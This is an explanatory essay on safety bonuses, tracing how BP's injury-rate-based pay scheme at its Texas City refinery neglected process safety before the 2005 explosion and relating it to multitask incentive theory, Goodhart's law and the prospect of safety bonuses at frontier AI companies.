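# Bonuses Tied to Safety Metrics: BP Texas City and the Case of AI Companies

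## The Texas City explosion and how refineries measure safety

A safety bonus is pay that depends on a measured safety result, most often the number of injuries in a year. Employers in hazardous industries have long used such bonuses to give workers and managers a financial reason to prevent accidents. At BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, the bonus plan counted injuries but left out the condition of the plant. On March 23, 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people. Investigators later concluded that BP had measured safety badly and had based its goals and rewards on that measure. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now also face the question of whether to pay people for safety numbers.

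### The explosion

Texas City was BP's largest refinery and the third largest in the United States. BP acquired it in its 1999 merger with Amoco. About 1,800 BP employees worked there, and in March 2005 about 800 contractors were also on site for maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account of the explosion.

On the morning of the accident, operators were restarting part of a unit that makes high-octane components for gasoline, after a month-long shutdown. That part included a 170-foot distillation tower, which separates lighter liquids from heavier ones by heating them. Operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out stayed closed. The tower's level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so it could not measure how high the liquid had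 risen. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound.

The liquid then spilled over into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down its side to three relief valves. Pressure in the pipe roughly tripled and the valves opened. They discharged for six minutes into a drum with a 113-foot vent stack open to the air. The system dated from the 1950s, and neither Amoco nor BP had connected it to a flare, which would have burned the vapor off safely. The drum filled, and liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a flammable cloud. An idling diesel pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the cloud.

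All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary office trailers. BP had placed the nearest trailer 121 feet from the drum. The explosions and fires injured another 180 people and cost more than $1.5 billion. A shelter-in-place order kept 43,000 people indoors.

### Two inquiries with different tasks

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no power to regulate. Its investigators arrived at Texas City the morning after the explosion. Over two years they conducted 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and tested the failed instruments. The CSB modeled its investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had looked beyond equipment failure and the actions of the people most directly involved. Investigators therefore examined BP's management in London and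 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, as well as events in the control room. The board approved the final report by five votes to none. In it, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation."

The CSB also prompted the second inquiry. In August 2005, after two more serious accidents at the refinery, it urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety management. BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), an eleven-member group led by former Secretary of State James Baker and usually called the "Baker Panel". The panel assessed how well BP's corporate management oversaw safety at all five of its US refineries. It also assessed their safety culture, the beliefs and habits about safety that people at a workplace share.

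The Baker Panel's charter barred it from assigning blame for any past event and from duplicating the CSB's search for the root causes of the accident. The panel had no subpoena power and took no testimony under oath. It relied on refinery visits, interviews, a workforce survey, technical reviews by consultants and BP's documents. BP could comment on the accuracy of the draft, but the panel alone decided its content. The panel reported seeing no sign that anyone at BP, from board members to hourly workers, had acted in bad faith.

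These remits limit what each inquiry can prove about bonuses. The Baker Panel's findings describe how BP ran its refineries, largely as the panel found them in 2006, and don't explain why the tower overflowed. Only the CSB set out to trace causes, and it did so for one site.

### Personal safety and process safety

Both inquiries relied on a basic distinction in the oil and chemical industries between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions caused by failures of equipment, procedures or design. The overfilling of the tower at Texas City was a process safety accident.

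Falls and explosions call for different protection. The Baker Panel explains that the safeguards against a fall are few and simple (training, a machine guard, protective equipment), and that the worker at risk has at least nominal control over them. Protection against an explosion depends on many layers that no single worker controls, including physical ones such as alarms, relief valves and the site's layout, as well as procedures, training and supervision. At Texas City, several layers failed on the same day: the level instrument, the alarm, the startup procedure, the vent system and the placement of trailers.

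Because there are several layers, a serious failure often does no harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Between 1995 and the day of the accident, the same drum and stack had four other serious releases that formed vapor clouds at ground level, according to early CSB findings cited by the Baker Panel. The physical failures were much like the one in 2005, and the main difference was that none of these earlier clouds met a spark and ignited.

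Refineries track both kinds of safety with lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator measures failures that have already happened, such as the number of leaks in a year. A leading indicator measures whether people are doing protective work, such as the share of equipment inspections finished on time. Lagging indicators record real failures, but for explosions they come too late to be much use. Leading indicators give earlier warning but are less certain, since a pipe can fail the week after it passes inspection.

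Near misses can be classed as either lagging or leading indicators. The CSB treats them as lagging indicators, because each one is evidence that a safeguard failed. OSHA (2016), in a letter to an employer about injury statistics, listed the number of near misses reported as a leading indicator, alongside worker participation and training. Both classifications are sensible, because a rising count may mean that the plant is getting more dangerous or that its workers are getting more willing to speak up. Anyone who ties bonuses to the count therefore has to decide whether to reward a higher number or a lower one.

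### The recordable injury rate

For personal safety, US employers have a standard lagging indicator. The recordable injury rate is the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year:

recordable injury rate = (recorded injuries and illnesses × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 figure is the number of hours 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Dividing by hours worked lets a company compare sites of different sizes.

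Take an invented site with 1,600 workers, a little smaller than Texas City. Together they work 3.2 million hours a year. If the site records 16 injuries, its rate is 16 × 200,000 ÷ 3,200,000, or 1.0. Now suppose that 16 people still get hurt but four of the injuries never reach the log. The rate falls to 0.75. On paper the site has become 25 percent safer, and nothing in the number distinguishes this from a real improvement.

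Whether an injury is recordable depends partly on how it is treated. *General recording criteria*, a federal rule in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires employers to record cases that lead to death, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. They must also record certain serious diagnoses, such as a fracture. If a nurse closes a cut with stitches, the employer must record it, but if the nurse uses a butterfly bandage, the employer doesn't have to, because the bandage counts as first aid.

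Under OSHA's instructions, the rate includes deaths, although the CSB wrote in several footnotes that it excludes them. The recordkeeping forms that OSHA issues to employers list death first among the outcomes to record, and the total rate is calculated from the sum of four columns of the log, beginning with deaths. OSHA's *Incidence Rate Worksheet*, an older, archived form, uses the same four columns. The CSB may have had in mind the version used for national statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* gives the same formula but leaves out the deaths column.

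The discrepancy made no difference at BP because the company's own calculation included deaths. The more serious defect, which the CSB also noted, is that BP counted a death the same as an injury. At the invented site, one death would raise the rate by about 0.06 and fifteen deaths would raise it by 0.94, the same as an equal number of cuts needing stitches.

### Why a low injury rate is weak evidence about explosions

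Trevor Kletz, a process safety specialist whom the CSB quotes, pointed out that most accidents are simple mechanical ones, such as falls. A refinery's annual injury rate therefore mainly measures falls, strains and cuts, not failures of its pipes and vessels. Better boots and handrails can lower the rate even if the site's relief valves are corroding.

Explosions are also too rare for an annual injury rate to show how likely they are. Suppose that neglected maintenance raises the chance of a major explosion at the invented site fivefold, from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 20. In 19 years out of 20 there would still be no explosion, and the injury rate would be the same as at a well-maintained plant.

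In July 2004, managers at Texas City presented a visiting senior executive with a "best ever" injury rate. In March of that year, a ruptured furnace pipe had caused a fire and $30 million in damage, and in May a contractor had fallen to his death inside a tower. According to a count cited by the CSB, leaks at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. People at BP had this information, but the CSB found that senior executives considered intervening further at Texas City before the explosion and held back because injury rates had improved.

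The Baker Panel found that BP had a fairly effective system for personal safety but serious weaknesses in process safety, and it concluded that injury rates had not predicted process safety performance at the five refineries. One might have expected a company that is good at preventing falls to be good at preventing fires too, since the panel itself believed that most accidents of either kind stem from weak management systems. Five refineries are too few to settle statistically whether the two kinds of safety go together. The rarity of explosions is a better reason to distrust the injury rate, and it would apply to any plant.

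Like BP, other refining companies typically relied on the injury rate at the time, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a digest from March 2025. OSHA also used injury rates to choose which sites to inspect, and the CSB found that this national focus on workplaces with high rates had drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes. The injury rate was appealing partly because it had an official definition, employers already had to keep the records behind it, and they could compare their results with published averages. Process safety had no generally accepted lagging indicator, so the injury rate was the obvious choice for BP's bonus formula.

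### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do something dangerous, such as evade its developers' controls or help a user make a biological weapon. They also have to deal with AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or, on broader definitions, comes close to causing it. These companies compete to release better models quickly, and many of their employees hold shares that gain value when the company does well commercially. A safety bonus would give the same people a financial reason to take care. Its targets would also be much easier for a board, a regulator or the public to verify than a general promise to put safety first, since anyone with access to the records can count the evaluations finished before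 a release, the incidents in a quarter or the safety fixes completed on time.

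## What the Texas City bonus paid for

BP tied pay at Texas City to yearly targets through the Variable Pay Plan, a bonus scheme that covered every employee, and through individual performance contracts for managers. Both gave more weight to financial results than to safety. In the two years before the explosion, the safety targets in both concerned personal safety, and neither included a measure of the plant's condition.

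### The Variable Pay Plan

Payouts under the plan depended on how well the whole refinery met its targets, so careful and careless operators in the same job earned the same percentage. Refining executives in London approved the payouts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that "cost leadership" categories made up 50 percent of the bonus and safety 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004, the safety share depended entirely on the recordable injury rate. The remaining 40 percent of the bonus presumably went to goals such as keeping units running, since the plan's targets covered finance, availability and safety.

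According to the Baker Panel, the plan typically paid hourly workers about 6 percent of base pay, while a plant manager's target was 40 percent. Applying the CSB's weights to hypothetical salaries gives a rough idea of the incentive. An hourly worker with base pay of $60,000 would get a bonus of $3,600, of which $1,800 would depend on costs and $360 on the injury rate. A plant manager with base pay of $200,000 would get $80,000, of which $40,000 would depend on costs and $8,000 on the injury rate.

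Process safety could still affect the bonus indirectly. A fire that shut down a unit would reduce availability and add repair costs, and both could lower the payout. But this penalty came only after a failure, so someone who postponed inspecting a corroding pipe saved money immediately and lost nothing unless the pipe burst in the same year.

### Performance contracts

A BP manager's performance contract listed the results the manager had to deliver in a year and gave each a weight. BP used progress against the list in setting the manager's annual bonus. Managers agreed their contracts with their direct superiors. At the refineries, managers typically had contracts down to the level of superintendent, two levels below the plant manager.

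Financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight in the bonus. Health, safety and environmental measures together typically counted for less than 20 percent, according to the CSB. The safety measures were deaths, injuries that kept people away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents.

The Baker Panel reported a higher share for safety in both schemes than the CSB did. It said that health, safety, security and environmental measures had "historically" made up about 30 percent of a plant manager's contract, and that safety typically made up 30 percent of the Variable Pay Plan. The figures for the plan may differ because the panel was describing all five US refineries in 2006, while the CSB was describing Texas City before the explosion. The difference in the contract figures is harder to explain, because there the panel was also describing past practice. Both inquiries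 agreed that the contracts contained no process safety measure, so a larger safety share would have meant a larger reward for low injury rates.

Managers also took targets from Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries on operating cost, staffing, energy use and similar measures. Solomon had no specific measure of process safety. By its figures, Texas City was spending more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and in 2004 the site's managers set a goal of closing that gap by cutting maintenance spending 25 percent. The refinery was spending heavily because its equipment kept breaking, and Solomon's figures for the same year ranked it 79th of 82 US refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is not down for maintenance.

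### Cost cutting before and during the bonus years

In 1999 BP's chief executive set business units a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. At least one senior manager told the Baker Panel that progress toward a 25 percent cut became a milestone in every refinery plant manager's performance contract. If so, BP paid managers directly for a cut that one of its refinery leaders considered unsafe and refused to make in full. Texas City reduced its costs by about 23 percent. Managers there cut inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills, among other things.

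The refusal also shows that the contracts did not determine what managers did. Two managers with similar incentives could make different decisions about the same target.

Much of the deterioration of the Texas City refinery predated BP's bonus. An internal BP analysis from 2002 found that maintenance spending had fallen 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending 84 percent between 1992 and 2000. Amoco owned the refinery for most of that time. The analysis attributed the refinery's poor condition to the decade of reduced maintenance spending. The bonus can't have started this decline, but it may have made managers slower to reverse it.

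Some BP executives admitted to the Baker Panel that the company had invested too little in some of its refineries, but the head of refining said he knew of no case in which BP had refused money for a known safety problem. The panel therefore asked whether plant managers had requested too little money because they expected rewards for meeting cost targets. It could not answer, because budget records were missing, BP's budget categories did not separate safety requests from others, and most of the plant managers from those years had left their posts.

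The furnace fire of March 2004 shows how cost and schedule pressure affected a repair. In 2003 an inspector recommended examining the furnace's outlet piping, but nobody did. Workers later found thinning pipe near the end of a maintenance shutdown, and the refinery restarted the unit without repairing the pipe, which ruptured. BP's investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, found "intimidation to meet schedule and budget." A bonus weighted toward costs would reinforce that pressure, but a tight budget and a deadline can produce it without a bonus.

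### What happened to the measures outside the bonus

Texas City did measure process safety. A manager and four coordinators tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the completion of agreed safety fixes. The CSB found that, at the time of the explosion, none of these measures counted toward the bonus, the refinery's performance contract or managers' personal contracts.

The table combines figures from the CSB and the Baker Panel. A dash means that the inquiries gave no figure for that year.

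| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks (loss-of-containment incidents) | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Process safety action items closed | 95% | – | 79% |
| Overdue inspections of pressure vessels | – | 548 | 696 |
| Overdue inspections of tanks | 58 | 9 | 342 |
| Overdue inspections of relief valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |

Leaks rose by 52 percent in two years. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, since the figures count only leaks that staff recorded. But the refinery's equipment was available less of the time in 2004 than in 2002, which suggests that the plant was getting worse.

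People at Texas City did not neglect everything that BP left out of the bonus. The backlog of overdue relief valves fell by more than three quarters while relief valve testing was outside the bonus, so someone at the refinery evidently made it a priority anyway. After the explosion, the total inspection backlog fell from 1,788 at the end of 2004 to 133 a year later, although injury rates were still the only safety indicators in the refineries' business plans. Fifteen deaths and the attention of regulators were a far stronger motive than a bonus, but the drop shows that BP could clear most of the backlog within a year once it decided to.

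### The closure rate after 2003

An action item is a safety fix that managers have agreed to make, for example after an audit or an accident. The closure rate is the share of these fixes that staff have marked as finished. Texas City's target for process safety items was 90 percent. The rate was 95 percent in 2002 and 79 percent in 2004, and the site's process safety manager indicated that it had fallen since BP took the measure out of the bonus formula in 2003.

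This is the most direct evidence that the bonus affected safety work at Texas City. The bonus changed before the safety work did, and the manager who linked the two ran the group that tracked the fixes. But the comparison covers a single site, with one annual figure from before the bonus change and one from after it, and other things changed in the same period.

Money was also tight. In October 2002 the head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode", and a manager at Texas City ordered spending cuts that included a stop to new training courses. A 2003 internal review of maintenance found that budget constraints had prevented most action items from going ahead, which would lower the closure rate under any bonus formula. But staff had reached a 95 percent closure rate in 2002 after a decade of cuts, which somewhat supports the process safety manager's explanation. Total maintenance spending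 also rose 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, although much of the increase went to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, which would have left maintenance crews less time for planned fixes.

The closure rate also depends on how many fixes are on the list. Suppose staff closed 190 of 200 items in 2002, or 95 percent. If new audits and accidents then lengthened the list to 240 items and staff again closed 190, the rate would fall to 79 percent for the same amount of work. Texas City's list may well have grown like this, because auditors examined the site in 2003 and 2004 and the accidents of 2004 led to further recommendations.

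The 95 percent figure may also be too high. When the closure rate counted toward pay, staff had a reason to mark unfinished fixes as complete. Consultants who studied the refinery in late 2004 found a "check the box" habit, in which people completed safety paperwork and then gave the hazard no further attention. If that habit inflated the 2002 figure, part of the later fall came from more honest record-keeping.

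Monthly figures from before and after the change would help to separate these explanations, as would a comparison with a refinery that kept the measure in its bonus. Inspecting a sample of the fixes that staff marked as finished in 2002 would show how many had actually been made. Without such evidence, the change in the bonus is a plausible partial cause of the decline, but the size of its effect is unknown.

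The money was probably small for most people. Even if the closure rate had accounted for the full 10 percent allotted to safety, a typical hourly worker would have earned 0.6 percent of base pay from it. The change may have mattered more as a signal of what senior managers cared about. It would also have mattered more to the managers themselves, who had larger bonuses and more control over which repairs went ahead.

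### Was process safety ever in the bonus?

The Baker Panel wrote that BP had historically not included "any targets or milestones for process safety objectives" in its refining performance contracts or variable pay programs. Read literally, this contradicts the CSB's account that BP removed a process safety measure from the bonus in 2003. If the bonus had never contained such a measure, the before-and-after comparison would be meaningless.

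The most likely explanation is that the panel was generalizing about five refineries and overlooked a local exception. It reported that each refinery's bonus plan followed a broad framework from BP's global refining management but included some of its own milestones. The closure rate could have been one of these at Texas City. The CSB said the recordable injury rate was the single safety measure "for the 2003-2004 period", which fits this explanation because it implies that the formula had been different earlier. The panel may also have regarded closing action items as an administrative task rather than a process safety objective.

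The CSB attributed its account of the removal to the process safety manager, and that passage mentions a formula for calculating bonuses without naming the Variable Pay Plan. The manager may have been thinking of a different bonus or misremembered. The pre-2003 bonus documents would settle the question. The two inquiries agree that no process safety measure affected anyone's bonus in 2003 or 2004.

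### Three deaths and a higher bonus

Three people died at the refinery in 2004. A contractor died in a fall in May, and two workers died in September when they opened a pipe they believed they had isolated from its pump. A leaking valve had let hot water and steam build up behind a second valve, and the pipe had no bleed valve they could have used to check. By August, Texas City accounted for $136 million in process safety losses, more than 90 percent of that year's total for all of BP's refineries.

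The bonus went up anyway. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the plant manager told supervisors that 2004 had been the refinery's most profitable year, with more than $1 billion in profit. He also praised their safety efforts, which he said had prompted BP's head of refining to raise the site's bonus scores and "improve all of our payouts!" The CSB found that the deaths led to no change in the measures used for the Variable Pay Plan or managers' contracts.

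Such an outcome was possible because the injury rate counted a death the same as a cut needing stitches. The site had reported its "best ever" rate in July, two months after the fall.

The formula was only part of the reason. The plant manager's words suggest that the head of refining had discretion over the scores and used it to raise them. Executives could presumably have used the same discretion to lower the scores after a year with three deaths and a major fire. They seem to have believed they were rewarding progress on safety. In 2004 the site had expanded a program in which employees watched each other work and gave feedback on unsafe behavior. Employees reported 48,000 observations that year, but the program did not typically look at process safety.

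### The Telos survey

The plant manager had also asked for an outside assessment of the refinery's safety culture, saying he wanted the "brutal facts." In late 2004 the Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including the site's leadership team and 69 supervisors. It delivered its report in January 2005.

The consultants concluded that "production and budget compliance gets recognized and rewarded before anything else at Texas City." Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents. The consultants explained in a separate memo that managers watched individual safety closely because, like budgets, it "counted" for or against them during their time in the job. Avoiding the cost of maintaining equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come later, "on someone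 else's watch."

High turnover made that calculation more tempting. Texas City had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. Take a manager who expects to stay for two years and has to decide whether to replace a worn pipe. The cost of a new pipe would count against this year's targets. If the old one has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, there is a 90 percent chance that it will last until the manager has moved on. A yearly bonus rewards waiting in such a case, even if the expected cost of a fire is much greater than the price of the pipe. (The next section takes up the economic theory of how people divide effort between paid and unpaid tasks.)

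The survey is unusually valuable because employees answered it before the explosion, so hindsight could not have influenced what they said. The refinery's leaders also accepted the findings. The survey is weaker evidence about motives, because the remark about "someone else's watch" was the consultants' interpretation of what they had heard, and "rewarded" can refer to praise and promotion as well as to bonuses.

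A later survey by the Baker Panel suggests that the bonus was not the only influence. At Texas City, 56 percent of employees in jobs related to process safety agreed that short-term financial goals did not compromise the refinery's commitment to process safety. At BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, 83 percent agreed, although both refineries' bonus plans followed the same global framework. Cherry Point was smaller and newer, its managers changed less often, and its strong safety culture largely predated BP's ownership.

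### The warning from Grangemouth

BP had heard much the same criticism of its targets five years before the explosion. In 2000 its Grangemouth complex in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents. A BP task force concluded that the company had focused too much on short-term cost reduction and that the indicators in performance contracts had reinforced this. It wrote that safety "was unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions."

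The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also investigated and published a report in 2003. It found that BP had drawn false assurance from its injury figures and lacked indicators for major accidents. In discussions with the regulator, BP acknowledged that a falling injury rate could give "a false sense of security." In 2004 three of the company's senior process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of Grangemouth. The article urged other companies to develop indicators for major hazards.

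In 2003, BP's central safety staff told a committee of the board that the company would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but the staff's annual report to the committee the following year contained no figures on either. The CSB found that many managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth. But BP's own specialists had identified the problem and published a remedy, and the executives who set the targets did not act on it. BP's failure to include process safety in its bonuses therefore can't be explained by ignorance across the company.

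### BP's reply to the CSB

BP disputed the CSB's report when it came out in March 2007. Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, quoted a company statement expressing "strong disagreement with some of the content", particularly many of the findings and conclusions. BP did not elaborate, but said it had given the CSB more than 6 million pages of documents and made over 300 witnesses available. It promised to consider the recommendations carefully.

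In the *Personnel Today* trade magazine article *BP rejects US Chemical Safety Board's finding of institutionalised culture*, Pitcher (2007) took the statement as rejecting one finding in particular, that BP had an institutionalized culture of poor safety. But the words Pitcher quoted from BP mention neither culture nor bonuses, so it is unclear whether BP contested the CSB's account of its pay scheme.

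BP had already conceded part of the criticism about measurement. In December 2005, its own investigation of the explosion, led by the executive John Mogford, found that Texas City had many performance measures but "no clear focus on the leading indicators" for potential major accidents.

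## Why people work to the measure they are paid on

People whose bonus is tied to a measure can earn it by shifting effort toward the work the measure counts or by changing what gets recorded. A supervisor whose pay depends on the recordable injury rate could spend more time on handrails and less on relief valves, or could persuade an injured worker to accept a bandage instead of stitches. The first response requires no dishonesty, and economists have a well-developed model of it.

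### Two tasks and one bonus

In earlier economic models of incentive pay, the worker usually had a single task. The employer could not observe effort and paid for a result that also depended on luck. A stronger bonus brought more effort but made the worker's income riskier, and the best bonus balanced the two. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks instead. In one of their examples, a production worker has to make goods and look after the machines. If the employer pays by the piece, the worker may produce more and neglect the machines.

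With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the model has these parts:

- t₁ and t₂ are the effort the worker puts into the measured and the unmeasured task.
- B(t₁, t₂) is the value of that effort to the employer.
- C(t₁, t₂) is its personal cost to the worker, in money.
- x = t₁ + ε is the measure, where ε is a random error with variance σ².
- αx + β is the worker's pay, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate.
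- r is the strength of the worker's dislike of risk.

The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to make αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) as large as possible. Together, the employer and the worker gain

total value = B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is the cost of the risk that the bonus puts on the worker. The salary drops out because it only moves money from the employer to the worker.

If two tasks compete for the same time and attention, an extra hour on one makes an extra hour on the other more burdensome, so a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so they do some work even without a bonus.

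### A numerical case

Take an invented refinery supervisor who can divide some hours each week between preventing injuries, which the company measures, and inspecting equipment, which it doesn't. An hour of prevention is worth $100 to the company and an hour of inspection $300. The supervisor's personal cost, in dollars, is

C = 5t₁² + 5t₂² + 5t₁t₂ − 60(t₁ + t₂)

The final term represents satisfaction in the work, and the term 5t₁t₂ means that time spent on one task makes another hour of the other more burdensome. For simplicity, the example assumes that the measure has no random error. The supervisor adds hours of prevention until the burden of another hour would equal the bonus for it, and adds hours of inspection until another hour would no longer be satisfying.

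| Bonus per hour of prevention | Hours on prevention | Hours on inspection | Value to the company | Total value, counting the supervisor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $1,600 | $1,840 |
| $30 | 8 | 2 | $1,400 | $1,580 |
| $60 | 12 | 0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

At the highest bonus, the supervisor works 12 hours instead of 8 and spends three times as long on prevention. Yet the value to the company falls by a quarter, even before it pays the bonus. This happens without any cheating, and the measure accurately records the increase in prevention.

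### When the best bonus is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus in such a case:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on each task. C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how fast the burden of each task rises with more hours on it or on the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the time taken from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one, which is half an hour for the supervisor. The top line is therefore 100 − 300 × ½, or −50. A negative bonus would mean fining the supervisor for preventing injuries. If people can lower their measured results without adding to their burden, the fine would only lead them to do that, so the best bonus is zero.

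If an hour of inspection were worth $200, the formula would give a bonus of zero. At $100, it would give $50 an hour. Random error in the measure shrinks the best bonus but can't change its sign, so a more accurate injury count would not justify a bonus that draws people away from more valuable work.

The best bonus is also zero when the two tasks are equally tiring per hour and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. Any bonus then leads the worker to spend every hour on the measured task. On a fixed salary, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to follow the employer's instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. The homeowner also wants care and good advice, which aren't easy to measure. Commercial builders work to more standardized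 quality requirements that a buyer can check, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

In the version of the model closest to a refinery, an employee produces output and also maintains an asset the employer owns. If nobody can measure the asset's condition and both tasks matter enough, the best contract is again a fixed wage. But BP already measured the plant's condition at Texas City, so it could have tied bonuses to those measurements as well as giving costs less weight.

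In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that an employer can balance a worker's incentives by paying for the hard-to-measure task, however poor the measure, or by paying less for the easy-to-measure one. When time spent on one task leaves equally less for the other, the two bonus rates have to be equal, so if one task is poorly measured, the employer has a reason to keep both low. Holmström thought that a similar imbalance had probably contributed to BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and under that pressure a short delay in repairing a backup system can seem nearly harmless. He offered this as an illustration of the model and did not test it against evidence from the spill.

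### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the basic mistake in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". He urged organizations to reward the behavior they want. Holmström called the article "rather thin" on other ways to motivate people. In the multitask model, an employer who can't measure B may do better by rewarding A less.

Two "laws" from the same decade describe what happens to the measure itself. One is from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a pattern seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still used this wording almost fifty years later. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

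Goodhart wrote the original paper, on monetary policy, for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first reference to the law. Britain had changed its approach to monetary policy in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in a reprint of *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy." In safety, the regularity might be that sites with few injuries tend to have careful managers. That could well hold while nobody's pay depends on injuries. Once a company starts paying for a low injury rate, careless managers have a reason to produce one too, and the rate becomes less useful for telling them from careful managers.

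The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the likelier it is to damage the social processes it was meant to track. The indicator becomes less accurate, and the activity it measures gets worse.

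Campbell had examples of both. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their targets were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number. Some American police departments, under pressure to solve a high share of crimes, did not record complaints until they had solved them. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted it was mostly anecdotal. Neither law specifies how large the effect is or how much pressure is needed to produce it.

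### Changing the record

Holmström treats manipulation as a second task that raises the measure but creates no value. Suppose the measure is x = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is real work and e₂ is manipulation. A stronger bonus on x leads people to do more of both, even if they dislike cheating, and the employer pays for both at the same rate.

The US bank Wells Fargo gave its branch managers sales goals and measured their performance daily. When the bank tightened the goals, some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta's public schools, which had begun using test results to decide rewards, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. Holmström notes that the people responsible in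 such cases typically say they felt excessive pressure to perform.

Hennessy and Goodhart show how manipulation could grow with the weight on a measure. They model people who are scored by a public formula, such as one for consumer credit, and can alter their own data at a cost. If that cost rises with the square of the alteration, doubling a measure's weight doubles the manipulation and quadruples its cost. Splitting one weight evenly between two measures that are equally hard to alter would therefore halve the total cost. This gives some support to Campbell's view that several imperfect indicators are safer than one.

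In the same model, the designer of the formula can cancel out the manipulation by subtracting the expected amount from everyone's score, but only if the designer knows how hard the data are to alter. A refinery's managers would have to know how easily each crew can hide an injury. Hiding an injury is also simpler than creating false records, as people did at Wells Fargo and in Atlanta, because the injured worker only has to say nothing.

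### The decision to report

A simple model shows when a worker would speak up. Let p be the chance that a report leads to a repair, V the value of that repair to the worker, L the expected loss of bonus and D the expected cost of blame. The worker reports if

p × V > L + D

Suppose a worker cuts a hand on a badly guarded machine. A proper guard would be worth $2,000 to the worker, and there is a 40 percent chance that managers will install one if the worker reports the injury, so reporting has an expected benefit of $800. The worker would also lose a $500 bonus and face blame that is, on average, as bad as losing another $100. The worker reports the injury because the $800 benefit is greater than the $600 loss.

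If the chance of a repair were 25 percent, the benefit of reporting would be $500, and the worker would report without the bonus but stay silent with it. If the chance were 4 percent, the benefit would be $80, less than the cost of blame alone, and the worker would stay silent either way. In this example the bonus changes the decision only when the chance of a repair is between 5 and 30 percent. Silence at a site with a safety bonus is therefore weak evidence that the bonus caused it. A growing backlog of unfinished repairs would discourage reports even if the pay scheme stayed the same.

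A group bonus adds pressure from colleagues. Suppose the worker belongs to a crew of 20, and each member loses $500 if anyone records an injury. One report now costs the crew $10,000, and the other 19 members bear $9,500 of that. If the worker counts each dollar that colleagues lose as 5 cents, out of sympathy or fear of resentment, that adds $475 to the cost of reporting, which rises from $600 to $1,075. The worker who would have reported for an expected benefit of $800 now stays silent, even if nobody in the crew makes a threat.

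But colleagues also benefit from repairs. If they understand the danger, they have much more to gain from a report of a leaking gas line than from a report of a twisted ankle, so the pressure to stay silent should be strongest for minor injuries.

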